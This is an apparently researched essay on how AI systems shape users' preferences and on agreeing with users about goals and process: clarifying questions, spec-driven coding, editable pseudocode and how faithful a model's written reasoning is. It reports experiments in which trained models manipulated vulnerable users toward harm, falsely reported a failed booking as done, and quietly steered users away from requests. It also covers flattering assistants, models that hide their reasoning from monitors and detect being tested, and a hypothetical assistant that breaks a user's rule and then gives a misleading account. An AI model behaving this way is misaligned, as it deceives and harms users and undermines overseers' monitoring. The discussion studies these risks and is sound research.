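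In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and who rewarded encouragement. It learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another, it tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and learned to tell users the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving only 2% of users this weakness. The model still learned to encourage harm, but only for users whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

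Attempts to fix this had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but made little difference to its harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

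This is good evidence that short horizons don't prevent manipulation, but weaker evidence about changing what people want, because the therapy model mostly exploited wishes that the simulated users already had. A third setting is closer to Bob's case. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave those who tried it a good experience that raised their later ratings. The model learned not to mention the harms, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. They didn't use real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how common such feedback is among people. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough for a model to learn manipulation, and the 2% result supports them. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether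 more planning makes manipulation worse.

### Requiring every version to agree

The last of the eight objectives starts from a test that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. Every version of the person must expect to do at least as well under the AI's policy as under inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

*EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score when *R*<sub>θ</sub> is used at every step. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy can beat for one version of the person without being worse for another. This doesn't require comparing one version's points with another's. The AI may still influence people if every version welcomes it. Taylor, for example, can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. The AI could talk Taylor into either career, and the two future Taylors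 would disagree about which was better. But both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either choice.

The test extends an idea from the debate about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues describe that debate, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can produce that judgement, and suggested that people should approve both before and after. Bob's conversion passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's, because he approves of it only afterwards.

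The test's weakness is that few policies pass it. Inaction always passes, because the test compares every policy with inaction. If one version of the person likes inaction best, as the original Bob does, nearly any alternative makes that version worse off, so the AI must do nothing even if every other version wants a change.

Another example suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to this rule. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she doesn't want nudges. After exercising, she does, even for future occasions when she will be tired and won't want them. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would let the AI nudge Diana but not convert Bob. An objective that uses only the scores and probabilities can't allow one and forbid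 the other, because they are the same in both cases.

One could object that the model leaves out relevant facts, such as whether the AI told the truth or whether Diana had hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues largely accept this, but they doubt that designers could list all the relevant facts for a system that deals with every part of life. They also concede that their reward functions can't directly express a wish about how one's own wishes should change, such as Alice's when she asked the assistant to refuse her later requests. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Carroll co-wrote, goes further and rejects the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. That would explain why scores alone can't separate Bob from Diana.

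### Five conditions on acceptable change

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran try to supply some of the missing facts in *Constructive Alignment*. They think the unanimity rule would recommend inaction too often to be useful. They also think developers should govern influence, because it is "neither bad nor avoidable".

Their account begins with three claims about preferences. The first is that preferences come in layers: short-term wants, goals that are means to something else, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Alice's fast food order might therefore reflect a conflict between a craving and a commitment she has at the same time, rather than a change of mind. The second is that preferences also change with age, hunger, the approach of a tempting reward, or the act of choosing. The third is that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so asking them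 what they want also influences them. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are the same.

Kanwal and Tran's model separates preferences from factual beliefs, whereas Carroll and colleagues combine the two in *θ*. It also separates the AI's actions from the way designers present them. In Bob's case, this second distinction would separate the recommender's choice of video from a designer's decision to play the next one automatically. The AI tries to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being over time, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions.

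| Condition | What it requires | A weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | conflict between the layers of a person's preferences stays below a limit | a contented conspiracy theorist may have no conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | at the end, the person has little to regret about how things went | the converted Bob regrets nothing |
| Bounded influence | preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | everything depends on the baseline |
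| Epistemic integrity | errors in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow, on average | it doesn't cover changes in values |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | the less certain the AI is about what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open | it has no formula yet |

The conditions are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so on its own it would have the same flaw as final reward. But if the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity should rule out Bob's conversion even if he is happy with it.

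Bounded influence comes closest to Carroll and colleagues' definition. It measures the distance *d* between the preferences expected under the AI's policy π and those expected under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

The number δ<sub>max</sub> limits the change at any one step, and *B* limits the total. The baseline can be something other than inaction. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline.

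Because the formula compares averages, it can miss serious changes. If an AI were equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes, the expected preference would stay the same and Δ would be zero. The formula would also understate the effect of the therapy model that targeted 2% of its users if a developer applied it to the whole population. If those users' preferences moved by a full unit in the same direction and nobody else's moved, the average would shift by only 0.02.

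The paper also leaves open how to measure conflict, regret and distance, where to set the limits, and which baseline to use. A developer could therefore use the five conditions as a checklist, but couldn't yet use them to decide a hard case. Kanwal and Tran call the conditions "meta-preferences", but the framework imposes them and gives no special status to Alice's own request to be held to her diet.

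### A tutor, a therapist and a flatterer

Suppose a pupil finds maths boring and uses an AI tutor that makes her work through problems when she would rather have the answers. After a few months she enjoys maths. If she wanted to pass the exam all along and judges the lessons by that goal, every version of her may prefer the tutor to no tutor, in which case the unanimity rule allows it. If at the start she just wants to be left alone, the rule forbids it. Constructive Alignment gives the more sensible answer, because with a human tutor as the baseline, her new interest in maths is an ordinary result of teaching, and she endorses it afterwards. But the same baseline would penalise an AI tutor that inspired pupils much faster than human teachers do, which seems strange.

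Therapy is harder, because its purpose is often to change what a person wants or how they judge things. Carroll and colleagues describe a chatbot whose developer first learns a user's preferences and then optimises for them. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. The unanimity rule would prevent that, but it would also let the version of him who endorses those patterns veto treatment. Kanwal and Tran's conditions leave more room for treatment, but their demand for inner coherence could be a problem, because a therapist may have to make a patient more conflicted for a while, say by pointing out that his drinking is at odds with the kind of father he wants to be. Nobody has set the limit that would determine whether this is acceptable.

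The flattering assistant is the most worrying of the three, because people may like it from the start. If every version of the user prefers flattery to having no assistant, flattery passes the unanimity test. Honest help could still be chosen over it, but only if honest help also passes and no version of the user minds the switch. Epistemic integrity does better when flattery creates false beliefs, as when a novelist comes to believe that a weak manuscript is ready for publication and this affects what she wants to do next. But flattery can also work without false beliefs. Cheng and others found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a quarrel, which could reflect a change in how much they cared about the other person's side. To catch that, a developer would have to rely on bounded influence, and would need to know how people's willingness to apologise develops without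 the chatbot.

Judging by these three cases, influence seems legitimate when it works through accurate information and practice, when the person can see it happening and stop it, and when they would approve of it both before and after. The tutor and a good therapist can meet most of these conditions, though the person may approve only grudgingly beforehand. The flatterer's influence doesn't work through accurate information, and the person usually can't see it happening.

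### Sour grapes

Comparing outcomes with what would have happened without the AI assumes that people's existing wishes are a fair starting point. Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences question this. An adaptive preference is one that a person has adjusted to fit the options available. The standard example is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster distinguished this kind of adjustment, which happens without the person noticing, from deliberately learning to want what one can have.

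Suppose the bored pupil doesn't want to learn more maths because adults have told her for years that girls are bad at it. Inaction would leave that preference alone, and the unanimity rule would let it block the tutor. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, and that protecting someone's agency may then require intervening. This would justify helping the pupil, but it would also give the system's designer a reason to overrule what people say they want, a power that Carroll and colleagues hoped to avoid giving designers.

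Adapting one's preferences to circumstances isn't always a mistake. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many such preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that what matters is whether the person endorses them. For example, a runner who comes to love swimming after injuring her knee doesn't need to correct that preference.

AI systems can produce sour grapes without manipulating anyone. Suppose the user of the TODO app wants the list to sync between a phone and a laptop. The assistant tries three times and fails, and the user decides that syncing was never important. The user is now satisfied, and the assistant hasn't lied. But it has still influenced the user in Carroll and colleagues' sense, since without those failures the user would presumably still want syncing. Bruckner's approach suggests testing whether this matters by telling the user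 that another tool could sync the list and seeing whether they want it after all.

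## Specification alignment: agreeing on what is to be done

Alice's assistant and Bob's recommender can change what people want over months or years, but the user who types "Write a TODO app" has the more immediate problem of getting the system to understand the request. Michael Terry, Chinmay Kulkarni, Martin Wattenberg, Lucas Dixon and Meredith Ringel Morris, all then at Google, first divided alignment during use into specification, process and evaluation in 2023, and revised their account in *Interactive AI Alignment* (2025). Without running experiments, they combined ideas from alignment research and human-computer interaction to describe four existing tools, two for making images and two for writing code.

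The division covers people who use an AI system directly to get something done. Terry and colleagues study how a person and a system can misunderstand each other even when the system is trying to help. They set aside deceptive AI, wider questions of safety, and specification gaming, in which a system exploits loopholes in its objective. Their account offers no protection against a system that agrees to a specification and then deliberately ignores it.

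Specification alignment has three steps. First, the user gives the system a specification, which describes the outcome they want, or the system infers one, as GitHub Copilot does when it suggests code based on what is already in the file. Second, the user checks whether the system has interpreted the specification correctly. Third, if it hasn't, they refine the interpretation until the user is reasonably certain that it matches what they want. For instance, if the system proposes a TODO app that runs in a web browser, the user might reply that it has to work offline on a phone, and the system would revise its proposal.

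Specification alignment is separate from the system's ability to do the job. If an image generator makes a photorealistic picture that leaves out half of what the user asked for, specification alignment has failed, but it hasn't failed if the picture includes everything and looks terrible.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two abilities separately. Its 100 tasks are built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. An AI agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client until it is ready to start. One copy of the agent then writes the software, while another copy, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants.

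The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the questions, but its software passed every test on only 67 of the 100 tasks. Part of that gap arises because a task has about five requirements and fails if any one of them fails. A model that independently met each requirement 92% of the time would complete only about 66% of the tasks. Across the nine models, code for a requirement passed its tests 86% to 91% of the time when the model had explained the requirement correctly, and 34% to 68% when it had explained it wrongly. In 6% to 8% of cases, the explanation was right but the code failed.

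Models also incorrectly explained 3% to 6% of the requirements that were missing at first but that the client later explained in full. This is a good reason for the second step, since a system may misunderstand an answer it has received.

### Learning what the system can do

Specification alignment runs in both directions, because the user also has to learn what the system can do. For example, if someone asks for code in a programming language that the system has never seen, the system should tell them it can't write that code. Terry and colleagues call this "bidirectional alignment", a term they borrow from Shen and colleagues but use much more narrowly, to cover only the first of the four changes on the human side, understanding the AI.

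Conventional software shows people what it can do through menus and icons. A chat box doesn't, and a few example prompts can't cover everything a general system can do. Some tools have other features that help users learn. For example, the image generator Midjourney has a "describe" command that returns four prompts describing a given picture, so people can learn which words work. Terry and colleagues suspect that a very general system may never be able to show users everything it can do, partly because some abilities emerge without anyone training for them.

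### Before, during or after the action

The user and the system can agree on what is to be done before the system acts, while it is acting, or afterwards. Agreeing beforehand is best when an action is expensive, dangerous or impossible to undo, such as emailing every customer. During the action, the system can state its interpretation and keep working, so the user can object without the system having to wait for approval. Agreeing afterwards makes sense when it is easier to correct the result than to describe it in advance. Copilot, for example, shows a suggestion, and the programmer ignores it if it is wrong. A system can also write several versions and ask which is closest to what the user wants. Terry and colleagues therefore recommend "appropriate levels of alignment" over complete agreement before every action.

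Delaying agreement risks little wasted work only if the system does little in the meantime. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, the agent took around 10 actions per prompt on average, but about 16 in sessions where it, rather than the user, made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

### When a question is worth asking

In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out when a system should act, ask or do nothing. His test case in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* was LookOut, a program that read incoming emails and estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. For each option, it weighed how good the result would be if the user did want this and if they didn't:

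$$EU(\text{act}) = p \cdot u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p) \cdot u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | The user wants a meeting | The user doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, doing nothing is best when *p* is below 40%, asking is best between 40% and 75%, and acting without asking is best above 75%. The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the program should be more certain before it acts.

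The user of the TODO app has definitely asked for something, so doing nothing is no longer a sensible option. The system can act on its best interpretation or ask first. If *m* is the chance that it has misread the request, *R* the cost of redoing the work and *q* the cost of a question, it should ask when

$$m \times R > q$$

The user might later say "Add a box for new tasks", which leaves open whether new tasks go at the top or the bottom of the list. The user might also say "Clear my finished tasks", which probably means erasing them, but might mean moving them to an archive that the user needs for invoices.

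| | New tasks | Finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreading | 40% | 5% |
| Cost of redoing | 3 minutes | 180 minutes of retyping |
| Expected cost of acting | 1.2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Cost of a question | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Better choice | act | ask |

The system should ask only about the second request, even though it is much less sure about the first. Asking about the new tasks would be worthwhile only if the system were more than 67% likely to be wrong, whereas for the finished tasks a chance of just over 1% would be enough.

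Sometimes a more limited action is better than either acting fully or asking the user. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz recommended "doing less" in this way, but doing it correctly. In the second case, the system could hide the finished tasks instead of deleting them, so a mistake would do almost no harm.

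The rule can fail when the system cannot estimate its chance of misreading, when the question addresses the wrong uncertainty, or when the user doesn't know the answer.

### The gulf of envisioning

Users often don't know what they want the AI to do. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) starts from the second of Norman's seven stages, forming an intention, which it says most research on interfaces took for granted. Designers of ordinary software matched its buttons and menus to things people might want to do, but a chat box lets users ask for anything and gives them very few suggestions. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between what a person first has in mind and a prompt written with foresight about how the model could turn it into a good result.

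In their example, a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may get a generic toast. A better prompt would explain that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for about five minutes with some humour and good wishes for the golf course. But writing that prompt takes much of the planning that writing the toast would have taken.

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to set out the task so that the model can do it, as when someone wants two pages cut to one but hasn't decided what matters most. The instruction gap is difficulty putting the intention into words the model will interpret correctly. The intentionality gap appears when the output arrives. Someone who skipped the planning has little to compare the result with, so they can't easily tell whether the model could do better.

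The instruction gap has probably narrowed as models have become better at interpreting loose wording. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, still reports that users consistently struggle to write prompts, but its source for this is a 2023 study. The other two gaps come from the user's planning, so a better model won't necessarily close them.

People also tend to fixate on the first solution they see. The user may spend an hour improving the first TODO app without considering that a shared calendar would have been more useful. This weakens the case for acting first and correcting later, because a three-minute redo only helps if the user notices that the work needs redoing.

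Subramonyam and colleagues draw on older psychology research and an analysis of three existing interfaces. They didn't run an experiment, so they don't show how large these gaps are. They suggest tools that ask about whatever a prompt leaves out, with questions such as "who is your audience?" Such questions can help a person form an intention as well as express one. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, also credits assistants that ask when a request lacks crucial information.

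### Do models ask?

Models may not ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on whether the questioner means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. Most models recognised many of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

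Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful and so teaches models to hide their doubts, but they didn't test this. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and many called clear questions ambiguous too, so they were partly just quick to see ambiguity. A wrong guess about Annie wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so by Horvitz's reasoning, answering straight away may often have been the right choice.

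Guessing is harder to defend in Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), where a wrong guess ruins the task. Annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. An agent can ask a simulated human, who answers only questions aimed at a real gap. The score combines precision *P*, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall *C*, the share of gaps the agent resolved:

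$$F_1 = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

| Four models, up to three attempts | Database tasks solved | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| All information supplied | 86% to 91% | 67% to 85% |
| Agent has to ask for it | 5% to 39% | 1% to 9% |

The drop is partly by design, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could rarely solve by guessing, and one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. But the models also missed many gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the gaps in the database tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%, while no model resolved more than 36% in the programming tasks. Training a smaller model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its results, so the weakness doesn't seem permanent.

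The timing of a question also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions a task normally took. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing part of the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Agents that learned it at the 10% point succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as agents with full instructions. Success fell to 50% when the information came at the 30% point, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly and helped somewhat until about the halfway point. These figures come from small groups of tasks, but they fit Horvitz's calculation, because a later answer leaves more work to redo.

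When Gulati and colleagues let models decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

Some gaps appear only during the work, so asking everything at the start wouldn't solve this. When Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask its questions from the task description alone, the share of gaps it resolved in the database tasks fell from 61% to 11%. A sensible agent would settle the goal early and ask about details as they come up.

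Newer models do much better when they are told to ask clarifying questions. In Li and colleagues' freelance tasks, the instructions required agents to clarify important details first. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions and 49% when it asked them, while GLM-5.3 Flash went from 5% to 39%. Given the complete requirements, the two models reached 75% and 71%, so their questions recovered only part of the missing information. The simulated client answered as many questions as the models asked, which few paying clients would do.

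Some evidence suggests that agents ask more when more is at stake. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic warns that the agent may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

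### Writing the specification first

Some coding tools now record the agreement in a document. In spec-driven development, a developer and an agent write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the specification as the only thing developers can review before code exists. For the TODO app, the specification might state that the list is kept when the user closes the window, which even a user who can't program could check.

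*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, as well as Reddit discussions and 266 public code repositories. Most practitioners wrote specifications only for some of their work, usually large new features, and skipped them for small changes and urgent fixes. This roughly matches the result of the ask-or-act calculation, although a mistake in a small change can also be serious. One team reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, and took about twice as long.

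The agent usually drafts the specification and the person reviews it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification, the shortest of which was "you can write the spec". The person's main contribution is then the second step of specification alignment, confirming the agent's interpretation. Without a careful review, the specification is only a longer version of the agent's guess, and many people don't review it thoroughly. Most of the interviewees who used these tools without having built one read specifications only in part or had other agents review them.

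Agents' plans also tend to be weakest on how to check the work. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents established before coding with a verified list of what they should have established. Claude Code covered 80% of the points about where to make a change, 65% of those about the approach, and 42% of those about constraints and validation. Two other agents did worse, but their coverage declined in the same order.

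It is unclear whether specifications lead to better software. Most practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that agents became more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models, and one team that had used the method for months wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Some found that reading the agent's draft made their own intent clearer, because they saw what they had not yet decided. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come less from giving the agent a specification than from working out the goal first. If so, a specification works partly by narrowing the gulf of envisioning, and it might help even if the agent never saw it. They propose testing this by comparing developers who write a specification and give it to the agent, developers who write one and withhold it, and developers who write none.

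Most of the toolmakers interviewed wanted specifications to state what to build and leave how to build it for a separate document. Yet about 78% of the specifications in the repositories also contained implementation details, often the names of particular functions or files. Developers added these details where they didn't trust the agent to choose well, or where it lacked information that only their team had.

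## Process alignment: agreeing on how it is done

Terry and colleagues define process alignment as the user's ability to control or influence how the AI produces the outcome. In their example, a coding assistant lists the libraries and coding style it will use for the TODO app, so the user can object. Developers who put function and file names into a specification are also telling the agent how to work, as well as what to build.

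The user might care how the app was made even if it works perfectly. The assistant may have run an expensive model for an hour when a cheap one would have been enough, copied code that the user's company isn't allowed to use, or sent private data to a remote server instead of keeping it on the laptop. Users who worry about where code comes from can set GitHub Copilot to block suggestions that match public code. The process also matters for safety, because an agent can do harm on the way to a good result, for example by deleting old files to make room for the app.

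How a task is done is part of the goal for users who care about learning or authorship, but not for everyone. A user who wants to learn to program may need to write some of the code, so a finished app defeats the purpose. Artists may want a picture to be their own work. *PromptPaint* (Chung and Adar, 2023) found that people felt some ownership of pictures they made with an image generator, but that this depended on their expertise and on how well the picture matched their expectations.

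### Control and visibility

Process alignment includes both control over the process and visibility into it, and a system can offer one without the other. Midjourney has a "chaos" setting that makes its pictures more varied, but nothing in the interface shows what a particular value will do. An agent might display every command it runs but have no pause button.

Like agreement on the goal, control over the process can come after the user has seen a result and knows more. Terry and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant with a fast model and a slower, more capable one. The user can try the fast model first and switch if its code isn't good enough.

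### A stand-in that the user can edit

It is often hard to give people reliable control over what a model does internally. Terry and colleagues suggest letting the AI produce a result, working backwards to a simpler process for producing it, and letting the user edit that process. They call it a surrogate process, after the simplified "surrogate models" researchers use to interpret complex ones.

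Their main example is a spreadsheet tool from *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023). Users type requests in ordinary English, and OpenAI's Codex model writes Python code that the users never see. In the example, a journalist has a table listing each astronaut's hours in space and missions, with the missions separated by commas.

| Step | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
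| Request | The user describes the result | "calculate average mission length" |
| Code | Codex writes code and the tool runs it | the code divides each astronaut's hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions |
| Pseudocode | The tool translates the code into numbered steps in plain language | one step mentions counting "STS" |
| Edit | The user corrects a step | the journalist changes it to count the commas and add 1 |
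| New code | Codex treats the edited steps as a new request | the new code divides the hours by the number of missions |

"STS" is the label for Space Shuttle missions. Astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle get an empty cell, which alerts the journalist to the problem. But Joseph Acaba flew one Shuttle mission and one on a Russian Soyuz, totaling 3,307 hours. The first version would divide that total by one mission instead of two, giving an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. That number doesn't look wrong, but the journalist can find the error by reading the step.

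A bad process can also produce a correct number. In one session, Codex typed out a list of averages instead of calculating them. The list included the correct average for Acaba, 1,653.5, so someone who checked only that cell would have had no reason to object.

#### What the pseudocode changed

Liu and colleagues tested the tool with 24 people. Half got the pseudocode, and half got a version with general advice, such as breaking the task into steps and stating the kind of output they expected. Everyone completed all three tasks. The pseudocode group took longer on average (about 33 minutes versus 28) and needed more requests on the third task (4.5 versus 2.4 on average), but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups reported similar mental effort.

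The groups recovered from errors differently. The third task was to find houses that met three criteria, and Codex often checked only one or two. People with the pseudocode were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it. Over the second and third tasks, they started over 3 times, compared with 10 for the other group. In interviews, they said the steps helped them understand and trust the results. One participant, asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, saw at once that the tool was counting games the city had hosted.

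The study is reasonable evidence that a surrogate helps people understand what happened, but it provides no evidence that a surrogate saves time. The other group also had help, which made the comparison demanding, and the tasks were easy enough for everyone to finish. Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, so we can learn less from the study about the people who would need such a tool most.

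The pseudocode also helps users see how the program works more than it helps them control it, because Codex interprets the steps afresh after an edit and can change parts that the user left alone. When Liu and colleagues translated code into steps and had Codex turn the unedited steps back into code, the output was the same about 85% of the time.

### Changing the prompt while a picture forms

PromptPaint lets users intervene while an image is being generated. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt. PromptPaint shows the picture as it forms and lets the user switch prompts partway. Someone who starts with "banana on the ground" and switches to "a futuristic car" gets a futuristic car in the shape of a banana, because early prompts tend to determine form and colour and later ones the details. The user can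 also stop, return to an earlier step and try something else.

Here the user's change acts directly on the steps that make the picture, so no translation step can introduce errors. But the user has to learn how an unfamiliar process responds, and sometimes even switching prompts early changes little. Chung and Adar asked crowdworkers to compare five ways of adding something to an existing picture. Switching prompts partway preserved the original best but added the new element least clearly, so it suits subtle changes but not adding a distinct object such as a dog.

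### Why the process is hard to show

Terry and colleagues call the distance between how a person and an AI do a task, and between how each represents it, the Process Gulf. Few painters start with a canvas of random dots. A diffusion model also works with prompts as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. When a PromptPaint user mixes several prompts, the tool computes a weighted sum:

$$v = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

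Each *v*<sub>i</sub> is the vector for one prompt, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its share of the mixture. With equal shares of "cat" and "dog", *v* lies halfway between their vectors. This gives the model a definite instruction, though English has no good phrase for it. PromptPaint presents it as a mixture of two colours on a palette, so people can use the vectors without knowing they exist.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller mismatch. Python counts from zero, so asking for "the first item" in a list gives the first item, but asking for "the item in position 1" gives the second. Their tool adds 1 to such numbers before showing them to the user and subtracts 1 before returning them to Codex. This makes the pseudocode easier to read and slightly less literal.

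A surrogate can leave out nearly every detail of the AI's process and still be useful. Researchers have worked hard to explain how even a one-layer network does simple arithmetic, but the journalist only had to know that the code counted "STS".

### When the stand-in is wrong

By Terry and colleagues' definition, a surrogate may describe a way to produce a "substantially similar" outcome, so it can be useful without describing the process the AI actually used. This is a minor problem in the spreadsheet tool, because fixed rules convert the code that ran into pseudocode. The pseudocode describes that code but can't explain why Codex wrote it.

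The risk is greater when the model itself writes the account of how it worked. Suppose the user has told the coding assistant not to copy from a particular project. It copies anyway, then presents a list of steps that would have produced the same app. The user edits a step, gets the change they wanted and is satisfied. The list lets the user control the app, but it is not evidence that the assistant followed the rule. A user who cares about sources or safety needs a record that doesn't depend on the model's account, such as a log of the files it opened.

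Researchers' tools for looking inside networks can mislead too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several popular methods similarly produce plausible explanations of AI networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. The same standard would be useful for surrogates, since an account that would look just as convincing if the system had done something else is weak evidence of what it did.

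### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not accurately describe the process that produced the answer. It can leave out something that affected the answer, or give a reason that had no effect on it.

It seems to be getting easier for models to leave reasoning out of their explanations. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it less safe to assume that an explanation is complete, though neither shows that a particular explanation is false.

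To check a model's written reasoning, researchers need another way to see what the model was doing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into English. As The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains, one component turns the activations into text and another turns the text back into activations. If the second component can recover the original numbers, the text must have preserved much of the information in them.

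Liu and colleagues' test of their pseudocode was also a round trip, from code to text and back. Both tests show that a machine can use the text, but this doesn't guarantee that a person will read it correctly. In principle, two components that learn together could come to use words in their own way, just as the agents in the cooking game developed private signals.

Early results suggest that written reasoning omits some things. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method found the idea of being tested in Claude's internal activity on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark and in 16% of tests involving destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. Claude's visible text mentioned this idea much less often. These figures count how often the idea was present, not how often it changed what Claude did. To find out whether it did, researchers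 would have to alter the internal activity and see whether the answer changed.

#### Anthropic's change of direction

For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In his December 2026 update, Lindsey says that the team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within about 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic's production monitors already build on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

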